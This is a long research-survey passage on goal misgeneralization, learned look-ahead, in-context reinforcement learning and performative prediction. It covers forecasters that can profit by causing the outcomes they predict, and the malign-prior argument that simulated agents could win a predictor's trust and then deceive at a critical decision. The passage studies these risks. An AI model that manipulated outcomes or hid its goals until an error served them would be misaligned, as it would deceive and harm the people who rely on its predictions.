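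Several years before this planner was analysed, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that game-playing agents can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents in games where two goals always coincided, then tested them where the goals differed. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

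Other games gave similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key, and keys were scarce during training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

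The researchers wanted to distinguish these failures from plain incompetence. Their definition asks whether the agent's path τ is more likely to come from something with a goal or from something following a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here R ranges over possible goals, d over possible rules, and η gives the initial probability of each. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward even though the first quantity is larger than the second. In a small grid world where the researchers could calculate both, an agent that headed for the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while an agent that got lost had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. It also depends only on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues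 state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and their agents may have had no internal search.

The agents' critics also did not show what the agents were pursuing. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made that wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, away from the position with the highest value.

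The problem in CoinRun was easy to correct. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the test levels, without reward information from them.

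These remedies depend on the right kind of variety in the training levels. The agents had trained on huge numbers of different levels, which gave them general skills but did not determine their goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives an example from the game with keys. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake plays much like one that values only chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect keys. Adding more levels with few keys would therefore do little to correct the agent's goal, however many were added. Training variety that leads a network to learn a general method, as in the regression experiments, may still not determine its goal.

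Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of an agent's goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test with lines and gems in a simpler maze, where even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching an object is therefore weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it, and the study reports preference and skill together. The agents in these experiments had wrong goals but were not shown to have a planner. The Sokoban network does have a planner, but its learned objective is only trivially wrong.

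### Look-ahead in chess networks

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) also reports signs of planning in a much larger network, the one used by the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a hand-written search, but the researchers studied the network alone, on difficult puzzles it could solve in a single forward pass. A probe could predict the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The network also relied on this information. Corrupting the activations on the square where that second move would land had an effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%.

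Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, although the probe was much less accurate that far ahead. The network also seemed to consider alternative lines of play, but how it did so varied greatly with the type of position. It had been trained to predict how often the hand-written search would explore each move, rather than being directly rewarded for winning, and it apparently learned to look ahead to some extent by imitating that search.

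The chess network does not always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and most of the missed solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The Sokoban agent's plan is a good guide to its moves, since changing the plan usually changed the move, but in these chess positions the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

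## Networks that learn from reward inside their context

In Sokoban the targets are visible on the board, so a network can plan a route before it moves. In many other problems, an agent can find out what earns reward only by trying things. A network with fixed weights can still improve at such a problem if its input, or a memory it carries from step to step, records its past actions and the rewards that followed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The network adapts to data in its input, as in the regression experiments, but the data now include rewards, the outputs are actions, and each action affects which data the network receives next.

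### A bandit with two arms

The simplest example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms. Each arm pays 1 or 0, with a fixed chance that the player can't see. Suppose that every episode brings a new machine, and that each arm's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After s wins and f losses on an arm, the best estimate of its chance is

$$\hat p=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

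An untried arm therefore has an estimate of 0.5. An episode might begin like this:

| Pull | Arm | Reward | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

After the third pull A has the higher estimate, but the player switches to B. If n pulls remain, staying with A earns 0.6n on average. Trying B earns 0.5 on average for that pull. Half the time B pays, its estimate rises to 0.67, and the player keeps it. Otherwise the player goes back to A. The expected total is

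$$0.5+(n-1)\left(\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times 0.6\right)\approx 0.5+0.633\,(n-1)$$

The two choices break even when four pulls remain. With 97 left, as in an episode of 100, trying B is worth about 61.3 and staying with A 58.2. On the very last pull, A is better. (The calculation ignores any later switches.)

To predict payouts, a network needs only the estimates in the table, but to collect as much reward as possible, it must sometimes pull the arm with the lower estimate, because the result may improve its later choices. Its weights can stay the same throughout. It doesn't have to store the exact estimates, as long as its activations differ between histories that call for different actions.

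### Training networks to explore

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained networks to do this. Both groups used recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. The network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the total reward over many different problems:

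$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid a_1,r_1,\dots,a_{t-1},r_{t-1})$$

Here m is a randomly drawn problem, such as a new slot machine with several arms, and the policy π picks each action a using all the earlier actions and rewards r. No single arm is best on every machine, so training favours weights that use this history well. The name RL² refers to one slow reinforcement learning algorithm producing another, faster one.

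Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, froze its weights and tested it on new bandits. It lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, though more than the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. When the researchers left out the reward input, the network did no better than chance.

In another of their experiments, the network gave up immediate reward for information. The machine had eleven arms, and each episode allowed only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which arm paid 5. Trying the ordinary arms one by one would earn 11 on average, while pulling the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times earns an average of 20.55. The network learned the second strategy. Its first pull is useful whichever arm pays 5, so it is a very small example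 of an intermediate step that serves many different goals.

Duan and colleagues gave their agent two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same unknown place both times. They kept the hidden state between the two episodes and erased it before the next maze. In small mazes the agent took about 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439 on average, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. The same network design matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate the index's choices, so it could represent the better strategy even though training by reward had not produced it.

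In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues named these two projects as the existing research that seemed closest to producing learned optimizers.

### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer entirely by imitation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate problems and recorded the whole learning process, from the first unskilled attempts to the skilled ones at the end. The transformer then learned to predict each recorded action from the history before it. Because the recorded agents improve over time, predicting their actions accurately requires working out what a slightly better agent would do next.

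With its weights frozen, the transformer then acted in new problems and filled its context with its own results. In one problem, it starts each episode in the middle of a dark room of 81 squares and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. The transformer found the goal more reliably over successive episodes and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. When the context began with a record of mediocre play, this transformer stayed roughly as mediocre, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. The context had to span two to four episodes for learning within it to work well, because a shorter one contains too little improvement to imitate.

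The base objective in Algorithm Distillation is prediction error, as it is for a language model. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) points out that this differs from the usual objective of maximizing reward. A network can therefore come to choose actions that raise its reward without having been rewarded for doing so in training, if it learned to predict text or records from agents that were learning from reward.

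### What the networks compute

A network's improvement on a new problem doesn't show how it improved. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothesis that early networks such as RL² mainly identified which training problem a new one resembled and then acted as if it were that problem. The memorizing predictor did something similar with its list of regression rules. In a test of this for Algorithm Distillation, the reward was more likely to be under odd-numbered arms in 95% of the training bandits and under even-numbered arms in 95% of the test bandits. Algorithm Distillation's transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, while RL² did worse. The test bandits were not an entirely new kind of problem, since a few of the training bandits had also favoured even arms.

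In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to give the best move in grids and branching mazes, based on a record of earlier exploration, and then examined its internal computations. In the grids, the transformer needed only one rewarded visit in the record to perform nearly perfectly. It took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves, and often went through squares that did not appear in the record. The transformer computed partial results while reading the record, stored them alongside the memories, and retrieved them when it had to act. Textbooks divide reinforcement learning into model-free methods, which store how well each action has turned out, and model-based methods, which use a map of the environment to look ahead. Fang and Rajan concluded that the transformer used neither in its standard form.

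Another candidate is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of a situation towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the situation that follows. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) studies whether transformers do this within a forward pass. A network that did this would estimate how well a given policy does, which is still fitting data, and something else would have to use the estimates to choose an action.

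### Do language models learn from reward?

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that ordinary language models can already do reinforcement learning in context. They had GPT-4.1 attempt each problem repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and their numerical scores in the input. One task was to reach 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Within 50 attempts the model solved 90% of these puzzles, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. It did worse when the researchers set all scores to zero or kept only the last three attempts. In another model, 29% of the attention heads examined gave significantly more or less attention to high-scoring answers, compared with about 5% expected by chance. That result is harder to interpret, because good answers also differ from bad ones in their wording.

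In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept a model's earlier attempts in the input and changed only their scores, to separate the effect of the scores from that of the attempts. On two programming benchmarks and a text game about science experiments, a model with nine billion weights improved almost as much when the scores were flipped, random or missing as when they were true. They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts, making 360 combinations of model and problem. The attempts helped in 147 of these, and the true scores gave better results than both the flipped and the random ones in only 14 of the 147. This count slightly overstates the evidence that the scores don't matter. If they had no effect and ties never occurred, the true scores would still give the best results about a third of the time. Since 14 is far fewer than that, ties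 must have been common, and a tie can't show whether the scores matter.

The measurements of copying are stronger evidence. Showing a model its earlier attempts raised the share of new answers that repeated one of them from 16% to 34%. The model copied an attempt more often when its score was good and less often when it was bad, as expected from reinforcement learning, but this effect was at most about 14% as large as that of showing the attempt at all. Labelling every attempt a failure hardly reduced copying. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised how often the model repeated it from 3% to 13%, far more than any change to its score did.

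The two studies' results conflict even on the science game, which both used. Song and colleagues tested a different model there, and in the arithmetic puzzles their scores rated each step, which shows where an attempt went wrong. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion weights or models trained specifically to learn from reward in context. Kwon and colleagues' results make it doubtful that smaller language models rely much on the scores, but leave open whether the strongest ones do. They also show that improvement over repeated attempts is weak evidence of learning from reward unless changing the rewards has been shown to change the behaviour.

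### Search, control and the worry about learned learners

None of these systems has to search internally to improve. Abram Demski, who wrote *Selection vs Control*, pointed out that they might instead work by control, acting and then adjusting to feedback as a thermostat does.

Demski argued that a learned reinforcement learner, unlike a thermostat, might discover new strategies, because it can adapt to unfamiliar situations and arrive at clever behaviour that nobody trained into it. It learns by trial and error, so it may have to do something harmful once before it learns to avoid it, whereas a planner can discard a harmful idea before acting on it. Control therefore carries this risk even though it sounds less dangerous than planning, since a controller doesn't use a model of the world to work out a strategy in advance.

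Demski suggested that training might build a second learner inside the first when rewards are rare, because an inner learner with its own, more frequent reward signal could make faster progress. That signal would be a learned objective, and it could differ from the base objective. Evan Hubinger offered a simpler reason in the same discussion. Training can change the weights only after the network has acted, so any learning needed to act well must happen inside the network. Hubinger's explanation is enough to explain the bandit and maze results, where the true reward was among the network's inputs. The 2016 experiments provide no evidence of a separate inner reward.

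Demski later decided that such results were only a little evidence for learned optimizers in existing systems, but thinking about them had made him expect inner alignment problems to be more common.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah thought that the bandit results should surprise nobody. An agent facing an unknown slot machine has to use past results to decide what to do, and training finds a policy that does so. Shah compared this to a Pong agent that looks at where the ball is before it moves the paddle. A good policy uses those observations to explore and then exploit. He considered the results roughly no evidence that a network's weights contain a search algorithm. He also could not see how an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning could fail to learn while it runs.

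The mathematics supports him. Duan and colleagues describe their set-up as a single problem in which the agent is not told which maze or machine it faces. Laskin and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a policy that depends on a long history. The same function from histories to actions can therefore both learn and respond to its observations, and no test of behaviour in the training problems could show that it does only one of these.

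The bandit differs from Pong, however, because the rewards also determine which arm the network pursues, whereas the ball's position only tells the agent how to reach a goal that never changes. Different rewards would send the same frozen network to a different arm, so it can be retargeted in a way that a Pong player cannot, although only among the arms.

The two descriptions lead to different expectations about unfamiliar problems. A policy that has learned a large set of responses should fail when rewards follow a pattern unlike any in training, whereas a general learning method should keep working, perhaps more slowly. The experiment with odd and even arms was a mild test of this difference. Evidence from inside the network would be more direct. If researchers found activations that stored an estimate for each arm, changed in the same way after every reward, and altered the agent's choices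 when overwritten, "learning algorithm" would be an informative description. If they instead found a patchwork of unrelated responses, that would support Shah's description.

A network's behaviour can also be misleading about whether it searches. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a task in which each first move usually leads to one of two places but occasionally to the other. If a reward follows an unusual transition, an agent that looks ahead will switch to the move that usually leads to the rewarded place, while a simple model-free learner will repeat the move it just made. The network switched, but the researchers suspected that it was model-free, because a suitable internal summary of past events can produce the same choices without look-ahead.

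### How far the reward reaches

Training a network on reward instead of prediction error favours acting for the sake of results, which no regression network is trained to do. Which results count depends on which rewards training adds together. In RL², training adds up the rewards from both episodes in a maze, so it favours an agent that explores in the first episode if this shortens the second. The sum leaves out the next maze, and nothing the agent does carries over to it, so an agent that sacrificed reward in one maze to prepare for another would only score worse.

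Developers set this boundary when they choose which rewards to add up and when to erase the memory. The boundary describes what training favoured, but an agent's behaviour may continue past it. Duan and colleagues trained agents on two episodes per maze. When given five episodes, the agents still reached the target faster than on their first attempt. If an agent's memory lasted much longer than anything in training, we could not tell from the training objective alone whether the agent would also start to give up present reward for reward much later.

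The environment sets another limit, because a bandit player can only pull arms, and no arm changes how the machine records rewards. If one arm added 5 to every recorded reward, a network that learned from its rewards could pull that arm by chance, receive the higher rewards and keep pulling it, without having planned to change how rewards are recorded.

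## Predictors that can affect the world while optimizing only for accuracy

Training rewards a bandit player for the results of its actions, but it rewards a predictor only for being right. A predictor therefore seems to gain nothing by influencing the world, which fits the view from the Alignment Forum dispute that most functions are safe to optimize. This could go wrong in at least two ways. First, a predictor's outputs may change the data it later has to predict, so that training can raise accuracy by making the world more predictable. Small experiments have produced this problem. Second, a predictor that searches a very wide range of hypotheses may settle on one that contains an agent with its own goals. This concern comes from a theoretical argument about an ideal predictor that nobody can build.

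### Becoming more accurate by changing the data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news site that judges its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve by learning more about the readers, but its accuracy also rises if readers who are hard to predict stop using the site. The researchers call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. Such a change can be good, as when a collision warning makes the driver brake and so makes its own prediction false.

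The loss is the same whichever way accuracy improves, so whether training exploits the second way depends on the training method. Krueger and colleagues compared several methods on two very small problems they call unit tests.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. However, if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The second number has a variance of 1, so a prediction ŷ has an expected squared error of

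$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat y)^2\right]=1+\hat y^2$$

Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 raises this error from 1 to 1.25. At the next step, it removes the whole variance of the first number. If that variance is also 1, the errors are:

| Prediction for the second number | Error on it now | Error on the first number at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just over 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

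The higher prediction reduces the error being trained on only if that error includes the later one. Gradient descent on the current error alone pushes the prediction back towards zero, because the variance of the first number at the current step is already fixed and the slope of the error is therefore 2ŷ.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 points per step, and one that always defects loses half a point per step. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

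Ordinary learning methods passed both tests almost every time. When the researchers added population-based training, learners in large populations often failed, even though the loss and the reward stayed the same. Population-based training trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This selection favours whichever learners are doing well at the end of an interval, including those doing well because they improved their own conditions. In a large population, a few learners will improve their conditions by chance, and selection then spreads them. Shorter intervals also led to more failures, because they allow more rounds of selection.

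Population-based training could fail the second test even when it selected after every step, so selection over a longer period does not fully explain the failures. The researchers suggest that it also exploits a correlation between cooperating and being in good conditions, which arises because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can be misled by this correlation without any selection. With a particular starting memory and starting state, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without these, it always learned to defect. Setting a learner to count only the present therefore does not fully guarantee that it will behave that way.

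Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Another learner then gets the benefit of any sacrifice, so selection no longer favours the learner that made it. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

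The remedy did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network learned to predict which article each reader would click. The researchers built the simulation so that showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and how often readers returned depended on how much the top article interested them. The readers therefore changed even under ordinary training. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readers were typically all of one type.

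Population-based training caused more change in the readership than ordinary training among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity. If so, tests on weak systems would miss the problem. But a uniform readership is easier to predict, so the change may have caused some of the high accuracy.

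Context swapping had no clear effect on how much population-based training changed the readers, and it made ordinary training worse. The researchers think it is unsuitable for this simulation because the copies of the service diverge, so a learner adapted to one readership must then serve a different one.

None of these learners needed an internal search. The learner in the first test consists of two adjustable numbers and has no model of what its predictions do. Selection favours a value that happens to improve its score later, so inspecting the learner would not reveal a goal. A data-fitting optimizer trained the same way would face the same selection. Its internal score could still be squared error on the examples in its input, while its outputs acquired a bias that made later data easier to fit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a similar worry about far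 more capable systems, which might maximize their long-term accuracy by making the world more predictable.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

In the first unit test, the prediction for one number affects a different number later. A prediction can also affect the outcome it is about. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) gives two examples: a road that fills with cars because a navigation app predicted light traffic there, and a patient whose illness gets worse from the stress of a bad prognosis. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a cycle in which developers optimize a model and its release then changes the data. Many forecasts have this kind of effect, but a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. Another review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), therefore overstates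 how common the effect is when it says that it happens whenever a prediction concerns people.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

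$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. Here, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all meet this definition.

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading forecasts under which honesty earns the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic rule, which takes twice the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. In the bank example it gives these expected scores:

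| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

A forecaster that maximized its expected score would announce that a run was certain, which would make one very likely. If it had forecast 10% instead, the forecast would have been correct and the bank would probably have survived. (Under the logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the usual loss for language models, the best forecast is about 97%.) The forecaster doesn't need a goal involving the bank to do this, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict and its forecast can bring one about.

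Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest, so the example is not a special case. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the best forecast as close to honest as desired. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules that remove the reward for manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits.

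However, many training methods don't maximize the score in this sense. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, retrains the AI to match that frequency, and repeats. Each round of training takes the observed outcomes as given, so the forecast moves towards the actual frequency and stops changing when the two agree. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining, repeated gradient descent and prediction markets all lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) points out that retraining need not settle on the forecast with the lowest loss. In the bank example, it settles at a score of 0.82 and does not reach the 0.89.

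The forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%. Both forecasts are honest, but the bank probably survives at 10% and probably fails at 90%. So an honest forecast can do harm even though training did not favour it for its effects. Selection by score, however, would favour forecasts for their effects. If a newspaper chain ran a separate forecaster for each of many banks and kept copying the ones with the best scores, it would end up with forecasters that announced bank runs with certainty.

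Another approach is to make a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified Covid-19 example. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and there are always few cases with distancing and many without it. No single forecast can be right, because a high probability leads to few cases and a low probability leads to many. But two forecasts, "many cases without distancing" and "few cases with distancing", are both right whatever the officials do.

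This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the officials' decision. It also leaves half of the forecast untested, because nobody learns what would have happened under the policy the officials rejected. A forecaster could use a false forecast to dissuade the officials from a policy, and no later data would contradict it.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that a predictor could be dangerous for a different reason, which does not depend on its outputs changing its data. The argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which is an idealized method for predicting any sequence of bits. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and the weight of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

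$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,\text{ produces }\,x}2^{-|p|},\qquad P(\text{next bit is }1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits. After 0101, a short program that keeps repeating 01 has a high weight, so the next bit is probably 0. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

A predictor like this would be very useful. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of using one to predict what someone would say after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so that people can get the answer without waiting.

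In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) lays out Christiano's argument. A very short program can simulate a whole universe, because simple laws can have complex results and the prior doesn't penalize running time. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. He guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligent life, and which cell to read as the program's output. Some simulated universes will therefore contain agents with goals. If these agents discover that their physics is very simple, they may conclude that somebody elsewhere is using their universe as a hypothesis. They could then work out which cells a short program would be likely to read and take control of them. By making those cells match our observations, they would keep their program's weight high.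 Later, when someone relied on the predictor for an important decision, the agents could change the output to serve their own goals.

An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and also pick out one particular sensor on one particular planet. This takes many bits, so the honest program may not easily outweigh the roundabout one. The agents can work out some of this information by reasoning. They only care about places where somebody uses the universal prior to make important decisions, so they can focus on predicting what people in those places observe. Christiano and others call this advantage the anthropic update. Xu roughly estimates it at a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits.

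The predictor in this argument only fits data, weighting hypotheses by their length and their agreement with past observations. It does not score the effects of its predictions. But a heavily weighted hypothesis may contain a planner that treats the predictions as its actions. Like a deceptively aligned agent, this planner has a reason to be accurate until an error would serve its goals.

### Replies to the argument

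Xu argues that a program can predict well and later switch to false predictions even if the switch isn't written into it. The program specifies only some physics and a starting pattern, and the agents that emerge decide to switch for themselves. Xu makes this argument in reply to the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that keeps predicting well.

In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic doubted that the agents could know which parts of their universe to control. Nothing inside a simulated universe reveals how the program produces its output. If there are 80 output instructions and each can take one of three forms, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help in guessing among them. Christiano answered that the agents could write their message in many places at once, for example in the highest-energy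 events in their universe or in star-sized clumps of matter. A particular camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place for a program to read, and nobody designed it to be easy to find. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents would do no better than chance. It is harder to judge whether they would try at all, since they would never learn whether it had worked.

Nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that agents inside a program could influence someone who uses the universal prior but could not simulate them, because no computer can calculate that prior. The agents could simulate people who use a practical substitute. But a practical method has to give answers in reasonable time, so it would give little weight to programs that must simulate a universe first, and the agents could not influence its predictions.

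One commenter replied that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess what will win a government's trust without building a copy of the government. The commenter accepted that a predictor using the most efficient possible method would be safe, because no agent inside it could predict any better, but pointed out that real systems are rarely that efficient. The argument therefore applies only to systems that search over programs and are inefficient enough for one of those programs to predict better than the search itself.

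Cole Wyeth used to think that the universal prior would give such hypotheses only as much weight as they deserved. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), he writes that the prior now seems flawed to him because it ignores the fact that anything making predictions about our universe must be running inside it. The prior would therefore assign a low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than, for example, the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which somebody is simulating decision-makers explains why the data comes from a robot's sensors.

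Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have a great deal of computing power, and contain inhabitants who care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis based on that universe would also lose weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that a known limit on prediction errors makes the whole scenario unlikely. The predictor's total error, measured in bits, can exceed that of any given program by at most that program's length. But the limit doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of error. If the shortest honest program is 1,000 bits long, the limit allows about 100 such errors, and an agent that waited for the right decision might need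 only one.

The argument's practical importance depends on whether it applies beyond the universal prior, which nobody can compute. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks it does not depend on that prior. A reviewer of Xu's post similarly thought that any sufficiently powerful system could face the problem if it preferred simple explanations, stated its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and could reason about what other universes are likely to contain. The last requirement is very demanding. The debate has involved no experiments and gives no basis for estimating how likely the problem is in a trained network. It does show that fitting past data does not establish that a hypothesis has no goals.

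In linear regression, each candidate is only a list of weights. It can be badly wrong, but it cannot simulate a universe, recognise an important decision or delay an error until it would be useful. Christiano's argument does not apply to the regression network, and the reason is the simplicity of these candidates rather than the use of squared error as the score.

Language models fall somewhere between these extremes. Predicting text well requires some model of the people who wrote it, and those people had goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest that training a system to imitate human text may lead it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. This is a more ordinary way for agents to enter the hypotheses, since it doesn't require other universes. They also stress that predicting an agent is different from being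 one. For example, a forecast that a fraudster will lie is not itself a lie. But the difference matters less if the model's prediction of the fraudster's next message goes straight to the person the fraudster wants to deceive.

### When fitting data stays harmless

These cases suggest that neither training nor the search itself would favour a prediction for its effects if three conditions hold. First, the data must be fixed, so that the system's outputs cannot change what it has to predict. Second, training must reward only how well the current prediction matches its outcome, not whether it makes that outcome or later ones easier to predict. Third, the search space must be too limited to contain agents. The regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues met all three conditions, since their predictions never affected the data and the candidates they searched over were linear models.

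If the data are fixed, training can safely add up errors over many steps, because no prediction can make a later one easier. If predictions can affect the data, it helps to limit which of their effects earn credit, as the unit tests showed with ordinary gradient descent. The limit has to exclude credit for making the outcome more predictable, as well as credit for later steps. The bank forecaster maximizes its score on only one forecast, and this still favours causing a run. Neither fixing the data nor limiting credit helps against hypotheses that are themselves agents, because they would gain weight by fitting the fixed data well.

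A model that meets all three conditions can still lead to harm, because it can be mistaken or someone can use its accurate predictions to do damage.

Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI Predictor to meet the first two conditions. It learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Training may not use what happens after the system releases a prediction, and developers may not use accuracy after release to choose between saved versions of the model. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit. Developers may later add the observed effects of a prediction to the dataset for a new training run. Over several runs, this could resemble the newspaper's repeated retraining, which leads to honest forecasts but not necessarily to good outcomes.

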